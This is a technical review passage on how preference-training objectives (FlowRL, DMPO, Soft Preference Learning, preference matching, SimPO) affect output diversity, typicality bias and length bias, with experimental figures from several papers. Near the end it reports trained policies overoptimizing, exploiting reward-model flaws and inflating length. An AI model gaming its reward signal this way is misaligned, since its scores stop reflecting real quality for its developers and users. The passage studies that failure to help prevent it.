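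*FlowRL* (Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) draws on generative flow networks (GFlowNets), which learn to produce objects with probabilities proportional to their rewards. Its target multiplies each response's starting probability by exp(15 × reward), which corresponds to a KL penalty with β of about 0.067, within the usual range. If the rewards were annotators' log-odds and the starting model gave two responses equal probability, a response preferred in 60 percent of the labels would receive 99.8 percent of the output probability.

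FlowRL also adjusts the rewards and probabilities in ways that move the target further from the label shares. It samples eight responses per prompt, subtracts their mean reward from each reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If four responses are of the kind annotators prefer and four are of the other kind, the rescaled rewards are +1 and −1. These values are the same for a 51–49 preference as for a 90–10 one, so the target no longer reflects the size of the majority. FlowRL then divides log-probabilities, but not rewards, by the number of tokens in the response. For responses of equal length, this multiplies the weight of the reward by that length, which concentrates the target even more on high-reward responses.

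Even so, Zhu and colleagues found that FlowRL produced more varied solutions to mathematics problems than reward-maximizing methods did. This may be because even a very sharp target does not favor one right answer over another when both earn the same reward. Human preference data rarely produces exact ties, so a small advantage in reward would be enough to leave the rival response with little probability.

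The evidence on FlowRL's performance is mixed. Zhu and colleagues report that it improved on GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that scores each response relative to others for the same prompt, by an average of 10.0 percent on mathematics benchmarks. In the mathematics tests reported in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, however, FlowRL averaged 40.2 percent and GRPO 42.5 percent. *GFlowRL* (2026) removes the auxiliary network that FlowRL uses to normalize its target. This simpler version trained stably on models of up to 235 billion parameters, where FlowRL failed to converge.

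*Beyond Mode Collapse* introduces a method called DMPO, whose target does not include the starting model. The target gives each response sampled for a prompt a probability proportional to exp(reward/α), and values of α between 0.8 and 1.2 worked best. If the rewards came from annotators, this target would be close to their label shares. But DMPO compares the target with the policy's average log-probability per token, not with the probability of the whole response. For two 100-token responses with a 60–40 target, the matching loss reaches zero when their average log-probabilities differ by 0.41 per token. That difference makes the preferred response 1.5^100, or about 4 × 10^17, times as probable as the other. The paper states that a policy with zero matching loss samples responses in proportion to exp(reward/α), but this proportion holds only for the per-token averages.

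DMPO also keeps the ordinary GRPO loss, which pushes the model toward the highest reward. Its main tests used puzzles with many valid solutions of unequal quality, such as finding a short route through a set of cities. The score compares each solution with a reference solution and counts invalid ones as zero. DMPO averaged 43.9 percent on the text versions and GRPO averaged 40.1 percent. On versions with images, DMPO with the matching loss alone scored 38.5 percent and GRPO scored 38.4 percent. A program computed the rewards in all these tests, so the tests do not show how FlowRL or DMPO would affect a bias in human labels.

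One target, which Dymetman calls the filtered model, does treat harmful responses differently from matters of taste. It is the starting model with only the invalid responses removed. Training with reverse KL, the usual direction, cannot aim at this target directly, because the divergence is infinite for any policy that gives an invalid response any probability, as language models normally do. Forward KL avoids this problem. However, the filtered model requires a yes-or-no judgment of each response, which pairwise preferences do not supply. It would also preserve any bias that the starting model has among valid responses.

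Developers can also keep the same objective and change the data. Diverse Preference Optimization, for example, builds training pairs that favor unusual, high-quality responses.

### Soft Preference Learning in practice

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct on a public set of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. They held β at 0.1 and varied α from 0.1, which is ordinary DPO, to 1.1, slightly above the value for preference matching. They then sampled 16 responses to each of 500 new prompts. They measured diversity by how far apart the responses were in meaning, how much they disagreed logically, and how much their content varied, using GPT-4o-mini to judge the last two. They measured quality by the responses' success against GPT-4 on a chat benchmark, their average score from a separate reward model, and their probability under the starting model.

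Soft Preference Learning offered a better trade-off than DPO with a raised temperature in all nine pairings of a diversity measure with a quality measure. In six of them, it also beat methods that raise the temperature but exclude unlikely tokens. Quality still fell at high values of α, although the responses never became mostly nonsense. The best results came from values of α between those for ordinary DPO and full preference matching.

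Slocum and colleagues suggest that the loss of quality may come partly from errors in the labels, which a sharper policy would override by following the majority. Their formula points to another possible cause, which is that the starting model has less influence. With β at 0.1 and α at 1, if the starting model makes a text 10^50 times less probable than a good answer, its influence makes that text only 100,000 times less probable after training. There are so many possible bad texts that together they can then make up a noticeable share of the output.

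A test on mathematics problems shows the drawback of a higher α when some responses are wrong. Slocum and colleagues trained another version of Mistral-7B on a broader preference dataset and let it attempt each problem up to 128 times, counting the problem as solved if any attempt was correct. The table gives their results on grade-school problems for ordinary DPO and for Soft Preference Learning with α raised only from 0.1 to 0.11.

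| Problems and attempts | DPO | Soft Preference Learning, α = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 1 attempt | 34.2% | 24.3% |
| Medium, 1 attempt | 9.0% | 5.8% |
| Hard, 1 attempt | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Easy, 128 attempts | 98.8% | 98.4% |
| Medium, 128 attempts | 85.3% | 81.1% |
| Hard, 128 attempts | 48.8% | 58.3% |

More variety helped on hard problems, where the most probable approach often failed and many attempts were available. It hurt on easy ones, where the accuracy of a single answer fell from 34 to 24 percent. That drop is larger than one might expect from such a small change in α, because a problem has many possible wrong solutions and flattening the distribution raises the probability of all of them at once. Most users see only one answer, so the single-attempt rows matter more for them.

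Soft Preference Learning improved calibration, the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 70 percent, about 70 percent of them are right. Slocum and colleagues tested the probabilities that models gave to the options in the multiple-choice benchmarks MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. DPO made the model overconfident. Raising α reduced the calibration error until it was lower than before preference training, and accuracy stayed about the same. These results are good evidence that the method reduces overconfidence, but only indirect evidence about bias, because they compare the model's probabilities with the correct answers rather than with the share of annotators who chose each label.

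The experiment most relevant to viewpoints used the Political Compass, a test of 60 political statements. Each model wrote 32 open-ended responses to every statement, and GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). Slocum and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of the scores for each statement. On the median statement, Soft Preference Learning at an α of 0.2 had about the same spread as DPO at a temperature of 1.4, and both had a wider spread than ordinary DPO. The high-temperature responses often broke down into fragments of code and unrelated words, while those from Soft Preference Learning remained mostly coherent.

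A model's responses can be widely spread without representing a population. If a model strongly agreed with a statement in half of its responses and strongly disagreed in the other half, the standard deviation would be 1.5. If nine people in ten strongly agreed and one strongly disagreed, it would be 0.9. The model would score as more diverse than the people, but it would express the minority view five times as often as they do. Slocum and colleagues did not compare the scores with a survey, so the test cannot show whether the extra variety brought the model closer to public opinion. They also report no results on toxicity, sycophancy or response length, although part of their training data concerned harmlessness. Their experiments therefore do not test the predicted effects on a biased response or a harmful one.

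### Preference matching in practice

Xiao and colleagues came closer to testing matching directly. They trained Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B on human preference data, using either standard RLHF or the conditional variant of preference matching. For each test prompt, they generated two responses and compared the trained model's relative probabilities for the pair with the reward model's preference. They measured the difference as a KL divergence, which is zero when the two agree exactly. In the comparisons they highlight, the conditional variant reduced this divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 on OPT-1.3B.

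The two results test slightly different things. The Llama runs used the reward model's scores unchanged, while the OPT runs multiplied them by ten, because Xiao and colleagues treat the scale of the rewards as a setting to tune and think rescaled scores may be closer to people's true preferences. If the original scores were accurate, a policy matching the multiplied scores would turn a label share of 60 percent into 98.3 percent, just as standard training does at a β of 0.1. With the original scores, the best OPT result was a reduction from 1.17 to 0.89, or about 24 percent, rather than the 41 percent Xiao and colleagues highlight.

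These experiments used thresholds of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5. Hardly any whole response of a hundred tokens has a probability that high, so the training presumably applied the threshold to one token at a time. If so, the proof, which concerns whole responses, describes the experiments only loosely. That may be one reason the divergence stayed well above zero.

The conditional variant also changed the output in ways that the theory did not predict. In the highlighted comparisons, the average response grew from 108 to 254 tokens on Llama-2-7B and from 110 to 229 on OPT-1.3B. The models that matched the reward model's preferences more closely also had lower entropy, the paper's measure of diversity, even though the objective rewards entropy. It fell from 1.05 to 0.79 on Llama-2-7B and from 1.85 to 1.71 on OPT-1.3B. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have concentrated the model on responses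 that were already probable. Because the reward model was also the standard of comparison, any bias toward length or flattery that it had learned from the annotators would have counted as a preference to match.

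## Bias toward typical text and the influence of the starting model

The starting model influences the trained policy through the KL penalty and, less directly, through annotators' preferences. Annotators tend to prefer familiar text, which is also the text to which a language model assigns high probability. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2025) calls this preference typicality bias and argues that it is a pervasive cause of mode collapse.

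### Evidence that annotators prefer typical text

Psychologists have found that people like familiar things and tend to judge easily read text as truer and better. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same tendency in HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated each response separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses, where both responses in a pair answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings. They measured how typical each response was by its average log-probability per token under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5.

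A Bradley-Terry regression on these pairs gave typicality a weight of 0.57 with Llama and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other response in its pair would be preferred about 59 percent of the time. The weights were slightly smaller, 0.46 and 0.49, when Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness.

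Of two equally correct responses, the clearer and better organized one may be both more probable and more helpful. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites earlier findings that the quality of generated text falls when its likelihood is very high or very low, and that raising the temperature produces incoherence more reliably than novelty. Part of the measured preference may therefore be a reasonable taste for coherent writing.

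Zhang and colleagues also checked four other preference datasets against five base models. The models assigned a higher probability to the preferred response in 52 to 62 percent of pairs. This is weaker evidence about people, because the pairs were not matched for correctness and GPT-4 labeled one of the datasets.

Language models used as judges also favor typical text. In earlier work reviewed in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, they preferred text they could easily predict, regardless of who wrote it. The paper itself found that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but barely changes its preferences as a judge. Developers who replace annotators with a heavily post-trained model would therefore inherit a bias toward typical text that mostly existed before post-training.

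### How the bias sharpens the policy

Suppose a response's reward is q + w × ln s, where q is its quality, s is its probability under the starting model and w is the weight that annotators give to typicality. The optimal policy under the usual KL penalty is proportional to s × exp(reward/β). Substituting the reward gives

policy's probability ∝ s^(1 + w/β) × exp(q/β)

If several responses are equally good, the last factor is the same for all of them, so their relative probabilities depend only on the power of s. Any positive w makes the exponent larger than 1, so the policy becomes more concentrated than the starting model even where annotators see no difference in quality.

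Soft Preference Learning weights entropy by α, separately from the pull toward the starting model, so the exponent becomes (β + w)/α. The table shows the results of both formulas for four equally good jokes, with w = 0.1.

| Policy | Joke 1 | Joke 2 | Joke 3 | Joke 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Standard training, β = 0.1 | 53% | 30% | 13% | 3% |
| Standard training, β = 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0.05% | under 0.001% |
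| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, α = 0.2 | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
| Soft Preference Learning, β = 0.1, α = 1 | 28% | 26% | 24% | 21% |
| Preference matching (β = 0, α = 1) | 26% | 26% | 25% | 23% |

In this example, annotators barely favor typical jokes and would choose the first joke over the fourth 53 percent of the time. Standard training at a β of 0.1 still raises the odds between the two from 4:1 to 16:1. Preference matching retains the annotators' slight preference but not the starting model's much stronger one. With α at 0.2, the entropy bonus exactly cancels the sharpening, because α then equals β + w.

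The estimates from HelpSteer cannot be used directly in this formula because they are weights on the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula needs a weight on the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals 0.0057 on the total. At a β of 0.1, the exponent is then 1.06, not the 6.7 that inserting 0.57 would give. This narrows the distribution slightly, like sampling whole responses at a temperature of about 0.95. The exponent rises to 1.57 if β falls to 0.01, or if the responses are only ten tokens long at a β of 0.1.

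Zhang and colleagues have good evidence that the bias exists, but its measured size is too small to make it the main cause of collapse in long responses at ordinary settings. It could matter more for short answers and under a weak penalty.

### Passing on or flattening the starting model's own biases

If annotators have no preference among responses, not even for typical text, all rewards are equal and the optimum under a KL penalty is the starting model, whatever the value of β. The aligned model therefore keeps every default that the starting model learned from its training text.

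Whether a KL penalty preserves variety therefore depends on how varied the starting model was. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) trained a small Qwen model with penalties of up to 0.3, well above the usual range. On a set of tasks called PantryPlan, the starting model scored 0.91 for variety. With the strongest penalty, the trained model scored 0.93 and solved 83 percent of problems within eight attempts. Another method, which rehearses correct solutions found earlier in training, scored 0.56 for variety and solved 80 percent. Keeping a model close to its starting point also limits how much it improves with training. On a set of mathematics tasks, the same penalty again gave more variety than rehearsal, 0.10 against 0.04, but the model solved 21 percent of problems, compared with 82 percent for rehearsal.

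An entropy bonus weakens a default inherited from the starting model. When annotators are indifferent between two responses, the policy's odds under Soft Preference Learning are the starting odds raised to the power β/α. If one response starts at 1 percent and the other at 99 percent, the rare one rises to 9 percent when α is twice β, 29 percent when α is five times β, and 39 percent when α is ten times β.

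The rare response could be a neglected viewpoint or a slur. Its probability rises ninefold in either case, because the formula contains only its starting probability and its reward. Annotators would reject a slur if they saw it, and a label share of 10 percent would reduce its probability to about one in 600,000 under the same settings (β = 0.1, α = 0.2). But the starting model usually writes the responses that annotators compare, so a response with a probability of 1 percent appears in only about 2 percent of pairs. For many prompts, no annotator will have compared it with another response, and its score will depend on how the reward model generalizes from other examples.

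The 9 percent figure also assumes that each view has only one wording. Suppose instead that the common view has one wording with a probability of 99 percent, while 100 equally likely wordings of the rare view share the remaining 1 percent. If α is twice β, the rare view rises to about 50 percent. If both views had many wordings, all equally probable, the rare view would stay at 1 percent. An entropy bonus spreads probability over texts, so its effect on a view depends on how many texts express it.

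In one demonstration, Slocum and colleagues asked models for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member. The DPO model often repeated the same name, gender and family relationship. Soft Preference Learning with α set to twice β varied these details more, and the stories remained mostly fluent. One would hope for this added variety when a model defaults to a stereotype, but the demonstration does not separate the starting model's defaults from those that preference training added.

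### Values that reward models inherit

Removing the starting model from the objective does not entirely remove its influence, because developers usually build the reward model from a language model too. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models based on either Llama or Gemma. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One developer had previously trained a reward model on each base with the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love" and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

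The pattern held across 54 versions of the questions. Models based on Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher, and models based on Gemma ranked words about relationships higher. On average, the ten top-scoring words for the Gemma models included five about relationships and none about achievement. The Llama models averaged 3.7 about relationships and 2.3 about achievement. Christian and colleagues found the same split in the probabilities of the underlying language models, including the versions that had received only pretraining.

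They then trained their own reward models from both base models with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed early and stopped narrowing about a third of the way through a run on 77,000 preferences. In another set of runs, about 100,000 preferences largely removed the gap, though a Qwen-based model still differed from the other two at that point. A pair of reward models from another group still showed a marked gap after more than 630,000 preferences, possibly because their training method was designed to preserve features of the base model.

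These tests compare families of models, mostly on one-word answers. They show that identical labels can produce different rewards, but not which reward is closer to the annotators' views. Diversity-preserving objectives therefore treat a preference inherited from the starting model as a human one. If that preference adds 0.2 to a response's score, standard training at a β of 0.1 multiplies the response's odds by 7.4, and preference matching multiplies them by 1.2. Preference matching avoids the amplification but still reproduces a preference that no annotator expressed.

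### Asking for several answers at once

Verbalized Sampling, a remedy from Zhang and colleagues, needs no training. The user asks a model for, say, five jokes about coffee with a probability for each, instead of one joke. Zhang and colleagues reason that a collapsed model gives the most typical response to any prompt. If asked for a joke, it gives one particular joke, but if asked for a distribution, it may give one that resembles the range of jokes in the training text.

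Tests of the method covered poems, stories and jokes, with 30 responses to each prompt. The table gives the average diversity of meaning across models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | One response per request | A list of responses | Responses with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized Sampling raised diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1. Asking for a plain list, without probabilities, produced more than half of that gain in every task and nearly 90 percent of it for jokes. Human judges, who rated pairs of outputs from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), saw a larger benefit from adding the probabilities. For stories, they gave single requests 2.74, lists 2.76 and Verbalized Sampling 3.06. Diversity rose more in larger models than in smaller ones, where the basic version of the method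 also lowered quality somewhat.

*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found little advantage in asking for probabilities as well as all the answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the answers within 100 responses when asked for all of them, and 87 percent when also asked for probabilities. Llama 8B covered 92 and 94 percent, respectively. On factual lists, most of the benefit seems to come from asking for several answers at once, while the probabilities may help more in creative writing.

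Verbalized Sampling recovers much of the diversity that preference training suppresses. In the Tulu 3 family of models, the base model's diversity on the poem task was 45.4. With ordinary prompts, diversity fell to 20.8 after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8 after DPO, which is 24 percent of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed near 30 throughout, and the DPO model retained 67 percent of the base model's score.

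Asking a model for a list of answers with probabilities, when it works, restores the starting model's distribution, not the annotators'. When asked to name US states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to the frequency of each state's name in a large collection of web text. That frequency is a sensible target for undoing typicality bias but a poor one for avoiding stereotypes, because a successful prompt would bring back the stereotypes in web text in their original proportions. Zhang and colleagues prove that a list with probabilities can encode the starting distribution, but their proof assumes that the model states the right probabilities, which has to be tested empirically.

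### Describing a distribution and sampling from it

Tuned models are much better at stating a distribution than at sampling from one. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78 percent of its answers were 42. When they asked it to choose A with 70 percent probability and B with 30 percent, it chose A every time.

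They measured error as the share of probability that would have to move for the model's distribution to match the target. Across five such tasks, the average error was between 0.43 and 0.52 when the model gave one answer per request, even with step-by-step reasoning or worked examples, and 0.03 when it described the whole distribution. Raising the temperature could not eliminate the error, because some of the model's preferences were so strong that a 70–30 split would have required a temperature near 17, and the maximum was 2.

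A low error is unsurprising when the prompt states the target distribution. Opinion surveys are a harder test because the model must have already learned the distribution. Jang and colleagues had GPT-4o answer 100 Pew Research Center questions as 100 people with different demographic profiles. The pooled answers had an error of 0.46 against the real survey, compared with 0.22 when the model estimated the distribution directly. In a smaller test that repeated each question 50 times for the same profile, 57 percent of the question-profile pairs produced the same answer every time. On the 25 questions where the direct estimates were worst, their error was still lower than that of the pooled answers, at 0.34 against 0.49.

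Post-training appears to cause much of this failure. In OLMo 2, the sampling error rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.41 after DPO and 0.44 after reinforcement learning. A Qwen model with further pretraining on code sampled about as well as its base model, while the instruction-tuned version did far worse. The base models also had errors, averaging about 0.2.

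A model's answers can therefore omit minority opinions that the model could report if asked. An application that needs varied answers can ask the model for the distribution of answers and draw from it with a random number generator. Where each simulated person must answer separately, Jang and colleagues suggest shuffling the order of the options and rewording the question. This reduced the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36 and brought the differences between simulated Democrats and Republicans closer to those in the survey.

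### Fine-tuning toward a chosen population

Another remedy is to train on examples with the desired variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, and divide the model's by the target population's. A ratio above 1 indicates mode collapse, and a ratio below 1 indicates over-dispersion, meaning that the model's answers are more varied than those of the people it should represent.

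In the imagined survey on income inequality, the four options have 55, 20, 15 and 10 percent support, so two random respondents agree 37.5 percent of the time. A model that chose the minimum wage 99 percent of the time would have a ratio of 2.6. A model that chose all four options equally often would have a ratio of 0.67 and would give the least popular option 2.5 times its actual support. An entropy bonus with too large a weight produces this second error, spreading answers too evenly.

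Skobelev and colleagues fine-tuned four models on answers to three large social surveys. Before training, three of the models had median ratios between 1.61 and 2.92. After training on more than about 3,000 examples, all four had medians within 10 percent of 1 on every survey. On programming problems, the models started between 0.74 and 1.64, some below the human level and some above it, and fine-tuning moved all of them toward it. Supervised fine-tuning has no exponent that favors the majority, because the distribution that minimizes its loss is the one the examples came from.

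This result need not conflict with the large loss of variety that Karouzos and colleagues measured in Olmo 3 after supervised fine-tuning. The examples probably explain the difference, since Skobelev and colleagues used answers from many people instead of from a few teacher models.

Fine-tuning on a small sample can move a model away from the human level. One model began closest to that level, but early fine-tuning on a US survey pushed its ratio to 2.22 before more data lowered it. A ratio of 1 does not guarantee that the model's answers match the group's. If 80 percent of a group favor an option and the model favors it 20 percent of the time, both have a collision probability of 68 percent and the ratio is 1. Skobelev and colleagues prove that the gap in collision probability must shrink to zero as the model approaches the target distribution, but the converse does not hold.

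## Length bias

Length is the easiest bias to trace from the labels to the finished policy because it can be measured by counting words. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) studied three preference datasets, one labeled by human annotators, one by votes on a technical question site, and one by an automatic procedure that generates a better and a worse response. It found that reward scores were strongly correlated with length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) showed that models trained with DPO, which has no separate reward model, also exploit length.

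### Length in the labels and in the reward model

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) report in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* that annotators preferred the longer response in 58 percent of test pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A standard reward model built on Gemma2-9B agreed with the annotators on 81 percent of the pairs in which they had preferred the longer response. It agreed on only 48 percent of the pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one, slightly below chance. For a reward model built on Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 81 and 57 percent.

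These accuracies imply that the two reward models scored the longer response higher in roughly 69 and 65 percent of pairs, while annotators preferred it in 58 percent. Part of the increase arises because this comparison counts which response scores higher and ignores the margin. If annotators split 58–42 in favor of the longer response on every pair, a perfectly accurate reward model would score it higher every time. The increase still affects the responses users receive when a method uses only the ranking, as best-of-N does by generating several responses and keeping the top-scoring one.

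The 58 percent is not all bias either, since longer answers often contain more useful information. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tried to separate content from five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, meaning many broad claims in place of a few specific ones. For 100 questions per feature, GPT-4o rewrote a response to add the feature and then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions contained artifacts of rewriting. Three people compared the two versions, as did four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data.

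The reward models preferred the longer version in 60.1 percent of pairs, while the majority of people preferred it in 33.7 percent. For jargon, the figures were 47.5 and 20.9 percent. The reward models chose the structured version 89.5 percent of the time, about as often as people did. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of pairs. The human figure for length is uncertain because it is based on 89 pairs, and the agreement score that Bharadwaj and colleagues report implies that all three people agreed on only about one pair in six.

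They also examined 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one response in a pair had a list structure, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4 percent, although people in the controlled test mostly disliked jargon. Plausibly, jargon tends to accompany expert answers, so a reward model learns to score the jargon itself. How often annotators chose responses with a feature can therefore overstate how much they like that feature.

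### From a slight preference to a long-winded policy

Suppose two answers are equally good, 55 percent of labels favor the longer one, and the starting model gives them equal probability. Under the Soft Preference Learning formula, standard training (α and β both at 0.1) produces the longer answer 88 percent of the time. Raising α to 0.2 lowers this to 73 percent, and raising it to 1 lowers it to 55 percent. Since a model with no length preference would produce each answer half the time, the five-point bias in the labels becomes a bias of 38, 23 or 5 points in the output.

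This calculation treats the longer answer as a single text. But a long answer can be worded in many more ways than a short one, and the effect of an entropy bonus depends on the number of possible wordings, as it does with viewpoints.

The entropy of a response is the sum of the entropies of its token choices, so each extra token adds to the total unless the model is certain what it will be. Suppose each token carries one nat of entropy, equivalent to a choice among about 2.7 equally likely options. Ten extra tokens then produce about 22,000 versions of the longer answer for every version of the shorter one. An ordinary KL penalty does not favor the longer answer for having more versions, because the starting model has already divided its probability among them. When α is larger than β, training flattens the probabilities of individual texts, which raises the odds of a long answer by a factor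 of 22,000^(1 − β/α).

The table applies this to the 55 percent example. β is 0.1, and the starting model gives half of its probability to each length.

| Entropy weight α | Longer answer, one version of each | Longer answer, 22,000 times as many versions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (standard training) | 88% | 88% |
| 0.2 | 73% | 99.8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 99.98% |
| 1 | 55% | 99.99% |

Raising α weakens the length preference learned from annotators but creates a new one that no annotator expressed, and in this example the new one is far larger. The figures are extreme because they assume that training reaches its optimum and that every version earns the same reward. In practice, obvious padding would probably lower the reward at some point.

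### Measured lengths under an entropy term

Xiao and colleagues are among the few to report response length under a diversity-preserving objective. They tested the conditional variant of preference matching, which applies an entropy term to text that is plausible under the starting model. Across 18 runs on two models, average length ranged from 207 to 257 tokens, compared with 89 to 131 in the six runs with standard RLHF. Eleven of the 18 averages fell between 253 and 257, which suggests that a generation limit cut many responses short and that the real difference was larger.

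Length may also explain why measured entropy fell in these experiments even though the objective rewards it. The reported values, around one or two nats, are plausible only as averages per token. Multiplying them by response length gives the total entropy per response, which rose from roughly 113 to 201 nats on Llama-2-7B and from roughly 204 to 392 nats on OPT-1.3B in the comparisons that Xiao and colleagues highlight. The models seem to have increased total entropy by writing longer responses rather than more varied ones.

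The reward model's bias toward length probably contributed less to the longer responses. Multiplying the rewards by ten under standard RLHF lengthened responses only from 108 to 131 tokens on Llama-2-7B and from 89 to 110 on OPT-1.3B. But Xiao and colleagues did not compare output length with the share of labels favoring longer responses, so their results cannot show whether the annotators' preference for length shrank as predicted while the entropy term added a separate bias toward length.

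Reasoning models show a similar pattern. *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025), which uses entropy to shape rewards in mathematics training, found that responses got longer as entropy recovered from an early dip. The paper attributes this to more thorough reasoning, which is more plausible for competition problems than for advice about sleep. *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning* (2026) adds that entropy bonuses become more fragile as outputs grow. A bonus applied at every token also pushes probability toward irrelevant tokens, and this effect grows with output length and vocabulary size.

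The usual remedy is to divide by length. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024), for example, weights its entropy term by the inverse of response length. This can overcorrect, because many measures of diversity give short texts higher scores. In *Diverse, not Short* (2025), Deshpande, Ghose and colleagues applied Diverse Preference Optimization to very short stories. The responses it selected as preferred were on average 49.9 words shorter than the rejected ones. The entropy score used for the selection fell as stories got longer, presumably because it averages over tokens and later words are easier to predict. Scores from the reward model ArmoRM also fell with length, so reward models do not always favor long text.

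Deshpande and colleagues' alternative keeps only pairs in which the two texts differ in length by at most five words. Four people compared stories from models trained each way, and each judged the length-matched version more diverse in 52 to 73 percent of comparisons, though two of the four were involved in the study. The models trained on matched pairs still came to write longer stories. Deshpande and colleagues suspect this happened because long pairs were overrepresented in the training set.

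### Maximum-entropy RLHF

Maximum-entropy RLHF is the original form of preference matching with an adjustable entropy weight, α, so its objective has no starting-model term. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* connects it to an established method and tests it in training.

The optimal policy is proportional to exp(reward/α), so a response's reward equals α times its log-probability plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two responses:

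P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α × (ln π(A) − ln π(B))))

Here π is the policy's probability for a response. As in DPO, developers can fit the policy directly to recorded choices, but this version's formula has no starting model. This formula is the core of Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO), a widely used training method. SimPO also divides each log-probability by the response's length and requires a minimum margin between the preferred and rejected responses. Neither addition follows from the derivation. The paper describes them as practical fixes and says that SimPO would be prone to severe length exploitation without the division by length.

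SimPO learns from a fixed dataset. To test the objective on responses generated during training, the paper trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts from the TL;DR dataset. The entropy term was divided by length, so each summary earned

reward − (α / length) × ln π(summary)

Values of α ranged from 0.01 to 0.5, and the comparison runs used a KL penalty with β = 0.05. GPT-4o-mini compared the models' summaries with reference summaries. The main danger was overoptimization, in which a policy exploits flaws in the reward model and its reward scores no longer reflect quality.

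| Model | KL penalty, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, learning rate 10⁻⁶ | Entropy bonus, lower learning rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |
| Pythia 2.8B | Stable | Overoptimized | Overoptimized at 10⁻⁷ and 5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Pythia 6.9B | Stable | Overoptimized | Stable at 10⁻⁷ |

The entropy bonus does not explain the stable runs. At the low learning rate, the 1B model improved about as much without the bonus (α = 0) as with it. At 2.8B, no value of α produced a model better than the supervised fine-tuned one. The bonus the policy received shrank during stable runs and grew during overoptimized ones, the opposite of what one would expect if entropy protected against exploitation.

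The paper attributes the instability to the entropy bonus, which doesn't pull the policy back toward the starting model as a KL penalty does. A KL penalty grows as the policy drifts from the starting model, but an entropy bonus grows as the policy gives its own responses lower probabilities, so drift can increase the reward. Very tight limits on the size of each training update did not prevent the failure at 2.8B. Penalizing entropy instead of rewarding it prevented the failure in the 1B model at the higher learning rate for some penalty weights, but no setting gave stable improvement at 2.8B. Entropy therefore seems to contribute to the instability but not to be its only cause.

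At the optimum, an entropy bonus should moderate a reward model's bias toward length or any other feature, yet in these runs the policy still exploited the reward model's flaws. The evidence is narrow, with one run per setting, one task, fairly small models and an AI judge. The researchers abandoned a planned test on dialogue data because their DPO baselines would not train reliably. Summaries could not exceed 53 tokens, so the experiments provide little evidence about length itself. They also don't test Soft Preference Learning, which keeps a starting-model term and which Slocum and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset.

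### Correcting the reward

An entropy weight weakens every preference, including the one for length, but correcting the reward can target length alone. The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount per token, though this penalty can outweigh the task reward. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), subtracting a length term lowered the task reward at every strength tested, whereas multiplying the reward by a length factor let the task reward keep improving. For DPO, *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* adds a length term to the training objective and reports that it controls verbosity with little loss in performance.

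A fixed penalty per token also assumes that the bias grows steadily with length. Zhao and colleagues found that reward rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened or dipped. They train a small model to predict the reward from length alone, then train the reward model to fit the annotators' choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with that prediction. With Gemma2-9B, overall accuracy barely changed, but it fell from 81 to 69 percent on pairs where annotators had preferred the longer response and rose from 48 to 66 percent where they had preferred the shorter one.

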